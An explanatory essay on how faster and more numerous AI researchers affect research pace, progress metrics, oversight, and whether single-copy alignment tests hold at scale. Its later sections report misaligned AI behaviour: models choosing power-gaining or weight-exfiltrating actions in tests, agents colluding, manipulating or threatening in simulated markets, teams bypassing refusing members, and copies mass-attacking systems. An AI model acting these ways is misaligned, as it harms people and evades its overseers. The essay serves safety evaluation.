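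Economists often use an exponent to describe the loss from adding workers to a common effort. If *N* times as many workers achieve *N*^λ times as much, then λ = 1 means no loss and λ = 0 means that extra workers add nothing. Research labour has an exponent of this kind in the economist Charles Jones's growth model, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI.

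With λ = 0.4, a severe penalty, fifty times as many workers achieve 4.8 times as much, about the same as if the original workers were five times as fast. A thousand times as many achieve 16 times as much. To match a tenfold increase in speed, a developer would need 316 times as many copies, or only 27 times as many with λ = 0.7. The formula is a rough average over a large organisation that assigns its staff sensibly. It can't describe the Minecraft teams, since no positive exponent makes a larger group do worse than one agent.

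### The slow-corporation argument

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post written mainly by Ryan Greenblatt, he and Lifland try to estimate what an AI company could do with hundreds of thousands of fast, expert AI researchers. No one has yet seen such a company, so they ask readers to imagine a company much worse off than today's and then apply the same reasoning in the other direction. The last row of the table is calculated from the others. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

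| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like current leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
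| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. The post reduces the number of chips to match, so that all three companies have the same total computing and differ only in labour. It also sets aside any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from running a single experiment for decades.

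Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of NormalCorp's year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar increase in speed to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and a larger increase in number of workers. So anyone who agrees about SlowCorp should expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, unless adding labour helps much less than removing it hurts. Greenblatt's best guess is about twenty times as fast.

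The post accounts for one such reason, the parallelisation penalty, by making the increase in staff much larger than the decrease. Going from 800 people to 4,000 with λ = 0.7 has about the same effect as going from 4,000 to 200,000 with λ = 0.3, a little over threefold in each case. For the other reasons, Greenblatt argues from symmetry, imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and have only median researchers. Our own AI companies would look to them much like AutomatedCorp, and they might also suspect, wrongly, that faster researchers would be of little use. Without evidence about where extra labour stops helping, we have no better grounds for the same suspicion.

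AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much research labour as NormalCorp, counted as researchers multiplied by time. An estimate of twenty times the progress therefore already assumes that most of the extra labour adds little progress. But AutomatedCorp's researchers are also much better than NormalCorp's, so some of the twentyfold gain comes from quality, and the post doesn't separate this from the effects of speed and number.

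Critics of the argument point out that AI research groups may repeat each other's work. A thousand groups working in parallel might find the same twenty insights fifty times over, and someone would still have to manage the groups and combine their results. This objection is serious for the gains expected from more copies but weaker for those expected from speed, since a single group running 50 times as fast has no other group's work to repeat. Even a critic who fully accepts it might lower the estimate only from twenty times to ten.

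A limit on experiments is harder to overcome. Greenblatt argues that AI research has coped with enormous changes in the ratio of computing power to labour, because the computing power available for research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. But the largest training runs also grew. If progress depends on experiments near the size of those runs, researchers could run about as many in 2025 as in 2012, and this history isn't evidence of what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and the number of large experiments doesn't. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named computing power for large experiments and the time experiments take as possible bottlenecks. They said that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale.

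AutomatedCorp could respond by developing smaller models, because its chips could then run many more experiments that are large relative to the final model. Its models would be less capable at first, but progress would be faster. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much experiments on small models reveal about larger ones, and researchers disagree about that.

The symmetry is also open to doubt. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and today's researchers would have little idea how to use them in a week, because they have built their methods around far fewer chips and much more time. If the field had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions, it would have automated more of its experiments long ago, and SlowCorp might not do so badly. Part of its poor performance may therefore come from the sudden change and not from the shortage of labour. AutomatedCorp would suffer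 less from such a change because it would have 50 years of working time to adapt.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes an extreme view of the limit on experiments. It argues that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, because the chips could run experiments instead. By that argument, a successor of equal quality would be worthless for research. Companies evidently disagree, since Anthropic and OpenAI already use large numbers of agents in their research. Much of an agent's work is writing code and finding bugs, which can save experiments as well as use them. Still, running AI researchers leaves less computing power for experiments, and Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp spends a fifth of its computing power this way.

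In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labour can replace computing power. They used figures they had collected on research computing and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

AutomatedCorp's figures of 200,000 copies and 50 times human speed are close to those in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Lifland helped write. They are forecasts for the point at which AI researchers surpass human ones, and Greenblatt's own estimate is similar. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in the speed, which leaves a factor of about 17 for faster work and easier coordination between copies. The 30,000 agents running inside Anthropic in August 2026 were already about a seventh of the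 forecast number of copies, though some may have been idle and they weren't as good as the world's best researchers.

### Whether an acceleration feeds itself

Bostrom claimed that fast or numerous minds could build smarter ones, but he did not say how soon. The slow-corporation argument gives one estimate of the initial acceleration. How long the acceleration lasts depends on whether discoveries make further ones easier. Better algorithms lead to smarter or cheaper AI researchers, who find more algorithms, but researchers also find the easier ideas first, which leaves the harder ones.

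Cunningham and colleagues express this balance with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their basic model has two ways in which more efficient algorithms affect the pace of further improvement: directly, because earlier ideas make later ones easier or harder to find, and indirectly, through more capable AI researchers. Progress speeds up without any additional people or chips if

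direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on the pace of improvement) > 1

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% better algorithms directly raise the pace of improvement by 0.4%. They also raise capability by 0.8%, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by 0.5%. The pace then rises by 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8% in total, so algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If each 1% of capability raised the pace by 0.9% instead, the total would be 1.12%, and algorithms would improve by a larger percentage each year.

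The paper measures capability with a single score. A successor that is faster or runs as more copies, but is otherwise no better, could leave that score unchanged. Its extra speed or copies would then act more like an increase in the computing power available for running AI researchers. The paper treats that computing power as a separate input and as one of several possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour, data, and chips for experiments and training. If a bottleneck becomes more limiting, an acceleration can begin and then fade.

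They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to estimate how close the AI industry is to the threshold. To reach it, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents were introduced, based on the gains AI companies report for their engineers, though they believe the figure has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

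*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result with a model that adds research in other parts of the economy and lets higher output pay for further research. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation spreads fast enough. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, the organisation behind the researcher interviews.

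The two models differ mainly in their assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current AI systems already help enough to cross the threshold, while Davidson and colleagues assume software research is already fully automated. The models also aren't independent, since they share an author and the Cunningham paper builds on Davidson's framework. Neither includes a measurement of how much ten times the speed or a thousand times the copies would add to research.

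### Which tasks gain from speed or number

| Task | Effect of faster copies | Effect of more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a program that a test can confirm | More attempts per day | More attempts per day |
| A long calculation in which each step needs the last | Earlier result | None |
| Reading a thousand unrelated documents | Earlier result | Earlier result, until someone has to combine the findings |
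| A question whose answer nobody can check | More reasoning per answer, which may not help | Better answers only if the right one is the most common |
| An experiment that takes a month | None | None, unless there are chips for more experiments |
| A problem that the model never solves, however long it reasons | None | None |

Breaking into computer systems has a built-in test, because an attacker soon learns whether an attempt has worked. If a model succeeds once in a thousand independent attempts, a single copy is a small threat, but ten thousand copies would almost certainly get in somewhere, unless the failed attempts alerted the defenders first. If the copies were ten times as fast, the defenders would have a tenth of the time to respond.

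## Do current measures of AI progress register speed and copy count?

Suppose a developer releases a model that is equal in quality to its predecessor but runs ten times as fast and in a hundred times as many copies. If no copy ever has to wait, the new model's copies together produce a thousand times as much output in the same time. The two models would still get the same score on the best-known tests of AI progress, because those tests measure the quality of a single copy's work. Measures of what happens inside an AI company after a model starts work there would change, but a higher-quality model could change them in the same way.

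### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR put very different tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a human expert. The easiest are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest include research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

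Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Neither figure is the time the model needs. If it does a four-hour task in 20 minutes, a copy ten times as fast does it in 2 minutes and has the same time horizon. A comment in *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread, makes the reverse point about Anthropic's claim that one of its models had done software engineering continuously for 30 hours. Anyone could get a much weaker model to "work" for 30 hours by slowing down its output.

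Speed and copy count can still affect the result, depending on the rules of the test. A copy that runs ten times faster can do ten times as much reasoning under a time limit, but has no advantage under a token limit. A cost limit favours a successor that is cheaper to run. Extra copies help if the evaluator allows several attempts, or if the harness (the program that connects a model to its tools and manages its work) lets one agent start others.

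The two figures for Opus 4.5 can be used to estimate how much a second attempt could matter. If METR's curve has its usual S-shape, two copies try each task independently, and a perfect checker accepts either success, then the 50% time horizon becomes the task length at which one attempt succeeds 29% of the time, which is about 22 hours on this curve. The real gain would be much smaller, since two copies with the same weights tend to fail at the same tasks. But a test that gave only the new model extra attempts could show a large improvement in quality where there was none.

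*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI during 2025 came from two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing them. Including them would bring the measurement closer to ordinary use, but it would also make a higher score harder to interpret, because the cause could be better weights, a better harness or more copies working together.

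The measure also has a ceiling. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper bound on the model's ability. The tasks are also well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Making many attempts helps most when a checker can grade the results, so even a version of the test that allowed thousands of copies would exaggerate what they could do on tasks that are harder to check.

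### Benchmark indices and effective compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score from the previous section, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In essence, the statistical model behind it gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts a score of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that best fit the published results. An equal-quality successor gets the same results as its predecessor and therefore the same *C*. The index can register speed or number only if the underlying scores do, for example because a developer reports the best of many attempts.

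Effective compute measures the training that goes into a model, not the work the model does. It multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, made a fourfold increase a trigger for retesting a model. If a developer raises speed and copy count without new training, effective compute doesn't change.

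Anthropic's current policy includes a test for whether AI has greatly sped up research. Pistillo and colleagues quote the policy's wording, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", for which Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace. In principle, this test could catch any successor model that speeds up research enough, whether through better quality, higher speed or more copies.

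### Counting the work that AI does

Anthropic also rates how much of its research AI does, on a scale of automation levels from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents do most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. The company's R&D Automation Index, the share at AL4 or above, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

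These levels describe how independently agents work, which an equal-quality successor wouldn't change for any given task. But the index is a share of all work, so it may rise just because agents produce more. The table shows this with Anthropic's figures for code and AI-led work and OpenAI's figure for agent workdays. It assumes that the successor uses its whole capacity, everything people do stays the same, and the index weights tasks by output.

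| Measure | Before | Ten times the speed | A hundred times the copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of new code | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Share of research work that AI leads | 26% | 78% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 5.7 | 5.7 | 570 | 570 |

A thousandfold increase in output adds only ten percentage points to AI's share of new code, because that share can't exceed 100%. Agent workdays have no such limit, but they count hours of running time, so they don't register gains in speed. If agents became ten times as fast and staff gave them the same jobs as before, the work would take a tenth of the time, and the figure would drop to 0.57.

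Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together, since no single one tracks automation perfectly. None directly counts copies or measures their speed. The closest are the distribution of computing power among research activities and the capital share, which is spending on computing power as a percentage of all AI research spending. The capital share rises if a developer buys chips to run more copies, but it stays the same if each copy of the successor needs a hundredth of the computing power and the developer can therefore run a hundred times as many for the same money.

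Another of their metrics would register the second case. It measures how much less computing power a given level of performance takes than it did a year earlier, and they want developers to report this for running models as well as for training them. A hundredfold drop in the computing power needed to run a model would stand out, but it would only show how many copies the developer could run.

### Metrics for oversight

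Chan and colleagues also want to measure the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They expect faster AI researchers to widen it by producing more experiments, code and decisions for people to review. They also list reasons it might narrow. Agents leave detailed logs, for example, and automating routine tasks could free researchers to do more checking.

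The most direct measure of the gap is the share of AI-produced work that turns out to be defective, broken down by how much review it received. In a hypothetical case, agents produce 100 pieces of work a day, 10 of them faulty. Reviewers check everything and correct 8 of the faults, so 2% of the finished work is defective. The successor produces 100,000 pieces a day, 10% of them faulty, and the reviewers still check 100. The defect rate in reviewed work is still 2%, but the rate in all work is now almost 10%. A company that measured defects only in reviewed work would miss the change. According to Chan and colleagues, this metric takes the most effort of those they recommend for oversight, because the company has to tag outputs and track them afterwards.

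Time-tracking software is easier to introduce and would show how many hours researchers spend on oversight. But if they already review all day, those hours can't rise when the successor arrives. The number of incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the research process would reflect the higher output rate, rising a thousandfold if the rate per piece of work stayed the same. Misalignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, would give the same results if they test one copy at a time.

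### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most extensive outside attempt so far to measure AI's total effect on research at one company. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use.

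The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Unreleased models account for part of the increase. An earlier calculation by Anthropic without the newest ones gave 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

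Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave AECI results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, so progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

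METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers, but calls this very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. The uncertainty in both numbers is easily large enough for the true figure to be above 2.

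People who have seen the evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its early-warning threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

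Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

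The method also registers acceleration late. A successor of equal quality would get the same AECI score as its predecessor, so its release would look like a pause in progress. If it then helped staff finish the next model in half the usual time, the acceleration would appear only when that model was tested, after the successor had been doing the company's research for months.

### Measuring speed-up directly

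Asking staff gives an earlier but much less reliable answer. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's speed-up can't be taken as the company's. A twelvefold speed-up is still compatible with a doubled overall pace, because by Amdahl's law the pace doubles if 55% of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same.

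Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In METR's survey of AI use, published in May 2026, people said AI had made them 3 times as fast (the median answer), but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Output counts have a similar weakness. Anthropic stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His inference assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

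A controlled experiment could avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. But METR says in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that its randomised method for measuring how much AI speeds up developers is no longer reliable.

Even a perfect measurement of total acceleration would not show its cause. METR's 80% figure covers everything AI contributed, and during the year METR studied, Anthropic's models became more capable and the company also used large numbers of agents. Suppose a developer's pace has doubled because its AI researchers work twice as fast. With the exponent λ = 0.7 from the previous section, 2.7 times as many researchers at the old speed would have the same effect, and the original number of somewhat better researchers might too. If the researchers are faster, people have half as long to stop a mistake before its consequences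 spread. If there are more of them, people have as long as before but 2.7 times as much work to check. If they are better, the work itself may be harder to judge. The acceleration figure would be the same in all three cases, and benchmarks would identify only the third.

### Serial and parallel labour acceleration

One proposal expresses AI's benefit as an equivalent change in human labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines serial labour acceleration as fourfold if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and giving them up for technical staff who do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Parallel labour acceleration is fourfold if the company would be indifferent between keeping the AI and having four times as many equally good staff instead.

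A commenter on Redwood Research's blog prefers these two measures to the share of work that AI does, because AI changes which work a company chooses to do. Agents may write thousands of small tools that nobody would have paid a person to write, which raises AI's share of the work but may add little to progress. The commenter thinks the two measures are still flawed, because a company whose staff worked four times as fast would do different work from one with ordinary staff and AI. The faster staff would write less code, since writing it by hand would still cost more, and would spend more of their time on other things. This makes it hard for managers to say when the two companies would be equally well off.

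Reporting both the serial and the parallel acceleration would prevent a serious misunderstanding. AI systems that provide a serial acceleration of 4 provide a parallel acceleration of 7.2 if λ = 0.7, and of 32 if λ = 0.4. A company that announced a "32-fold increase in research labour" could therefore be describing the same benefit as one that announced a fourfold speed-up.

But the two figures measure the same benefit in different units, and readers can't tell from either how the AI produced it. A thousand slow agents or a few very fast ones could provide the same fourfold serial acceleration. To identify the cause, a developer would have to publish the copy count and serial speed alongside the acceleration, or vary them one at a time. It could give the same research projects to the predecessor, to the successor at the predecessor's speed and copy count, and to the successor with only its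 speed or only its copy count increased. If the first two did equally well in the same amount of time, any difference in the other runs would come from the added speed or copies.

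## Does evidence that one copy is aligned hold for thousands of copies?

Developers usually test a model's alignment one copy at a time, by giving it a task, perhaps one with an opportunity to cheat, and looking at what it does. But by August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once, and a group that size does as much work in a day as one copy does in eighty years. A developer that plans to run that many copies of a successor has to decide how much it can still conclude from tests of one copy.

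### The case for relying on earlier tests

All copies share the same weights, so starting more of them doesn't change how any one copy responds to a given text. If one copy deletes a file without permission once in ten thousand times in a certain situation, every other copy will do so at the same rate in that situation.

Copies of a model are easier to vet than human staff. A company that hires a thousand engineers has to vet each of them, because a good interview with one reveals little about the rest. A developer can test one copy and learn about all of them. If the developer trains a fault out of the model, no copy of the new version has that fault.

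Evidence that one copy is aligned applies to the others only if their weights are the same. A fast mode like Anthropic's meets this condition, but many faster models don't, because they are made by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that chips can read it faster. A developer can use benchmarks to confirm that such a model is about as capable as the original, but this doesn't show that it behaves the same way in rare situations, so the developer has to repeat the alignment tests on the new weights. For instance, if the examples used for distillation include few dangerous requests, the smaller model has had little chance to learn how the larger one refuses them.

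### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of a million, and each copy does 100 tasks a day.

| Copies | Tasks per day | Average failures per year | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.04 | 27 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.7 | 100 days |
| 30,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,095 | 8 hours |

One copy has about a 4% chance of failing in a year, while 30,000 copies together average three failures a day. Making the copies faster also increases the number of failures if they use their speed to do more tasks. The model is the same in the first row and the last, so the argument from identical weights is correct here, but it isn't very reassuring when failures are this frequent.

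Ordinary testing can't rule out such a failure rate. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. So a model that passes all of 10,000 tests could still fail on 3 in every 10,000 tasks, which would be 900 failures a day across the 30,000 copies. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need 3 million tests without a failure, which is as much work as all the copies do in a day.

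Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to get more information from a small test. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so even a query that gets a safe answer once has some probability of getting a harmful one later. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. Most queries in a test have a tiny elicitation probability, but a few have a much larger one and account for much of the risk.

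The forecast relies on a regularity in these highest values. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In a made-up example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third while *n* grew tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce the harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

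They checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries. For requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned because it would gain the model power, keep it running or move its weights elsewhere. Each of the 100,000 queries used a different set of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant. The forecasts of how many sets would lead the model to choose the misaligned action were off by a factor of about 11 on average. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries, was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

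An elevenfold error is good for this kind of forecast, but a developer that expected three failures a day could see either 33 a day or one every four days. Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most a thousandfold. From a test of 1,000 queries, that reaches a million, or eight hours of work for the 30,000 copies. A year's work is a thousand times that. They expect the pattern to continue that far, but testing this would be extremely expensive. The method also assumes that later queries are of the same kind as those in the test, and two-option questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does midway through a long job.

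*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI estimates a new model's failure rates from real use. The company takes old conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 it finalized its predictions before looking at any data from real use.

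AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, but that the method can't reliably find behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 3 million messages a day would contain 15 cases, and an agent's task usually involves many messages.

For even rarer behaviour, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers build a version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then calculate how likely the original is to give each one. They conclude that many harmful outputs that are rare for a "safe" model would still occur at the scale of real use. Developers can use this method, but most outside evaluators can't because it requires access to the model's weights.

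### When all copies make the same mistake

An average of three failures a day doesn't show how the failures are spread. Suppose a model always mishandles one error message, which appears in one task out of a million. The average is again three failures a day. But if a supplier updates a program that all 30,000 agents use, and the message then appears everywhere, every copy fails on the same morning.

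Copying an agent's memory can have a similar effect. If an agent has saved a wrong note about which files the company allows it to change, and an operator makes five hundred copies of the agent, all of them start with that note.

Even different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer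 key, which would mark two models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found an even higher figure, with models picking the same wrong answer 87% of the time when they got a legal question wrong. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote didn't always select it. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy somewhat, but adding more copies of the best model wouldn't have corrected the mistakes it makes consistently.

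Copies of one model don't always make the same mistake, because each picks its words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random by giving it the same task at least 30 times. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers differ from that average:

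error = bias² + variance

Averaging the answers of *n* copies divides the variance by *n* and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, the error is 0.20 for one copy, 0.05 for the average of 16 copies, and just above 0.04 for the average of a thousand. Researchers confirmed this pattern for groups of up to 32 answers by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, on difficult science questions.

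They also found that the random share of a model's errors grew as it reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. They concluded that advanced AI systems on complex tasks are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

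If so, a failure is less likely to strike every copy at once, and a developer could often expose it by comparing several copies' answers. But comparing answers doesn't help once an agent has acted, for example by deleting a database, even if 99 other copies would have left it alone. The conclusion is also least secure where alignment is most in doubt, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks for which they believed developers had trained the models toward the right target. They worry that bias would dominate if the target were wrong. Their experiments used models from 2025 and might not have revealed a systematic fault that appears only in unusual situations.

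The finding about length also matters for a successor that runs faster but not in more copies. A copy that runs ten times as fast could take ten times as many steps on a single job in one working day. If the developer tested the model on jobs of 100 steps, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave on jobs of 1,000 steps, even though the weights are the same.

Systematic faults are in one way easier to deal with than random ones, because a developer that puts one copy in the right situation will find the fault and then know how every copy would behave there. The hard part is thinking of the situation. Other copies are little help with this if they overlook the same things, which is also a problem when one model reviews another.

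### What groups do that single copies don't

Copies that work together read one another's messages and files, so each faces situations that a test of a single copy doesn't include. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals harm each other; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people don't want them to. It adds that a group may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has.

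Conflict is most likely between agents with different owners. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which 12.6% of the agents' emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, though nobody had prompted the agents to behave badly. A developer's own copies are easier to manage because one organisation controls all of them and can change any of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

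But agents that work for one owner and share one goal can still behave less ethically as a group than alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model across twelve tasks. In ten of the tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for clients in situations based on real cases where US regulators had penalised companies. Another model rated each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. This was partly because single agents refused the job more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded all refusals.

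When one agent in a team refused, the other agents often stopped emailing it and continued without it. If each of eleven copies independently refuses a request 90% of the time, the chance that all of them refuse is 31%. A developer that measures a 90% refusal rate in single copies may therefore find that most teams of this size have at least one member willing to do the work.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of such gaps. They asked a single agent and, separately, a team of nine agents on the same model to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could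 do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In the test set, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which alone would bring the average cost to $1,080 per patient.

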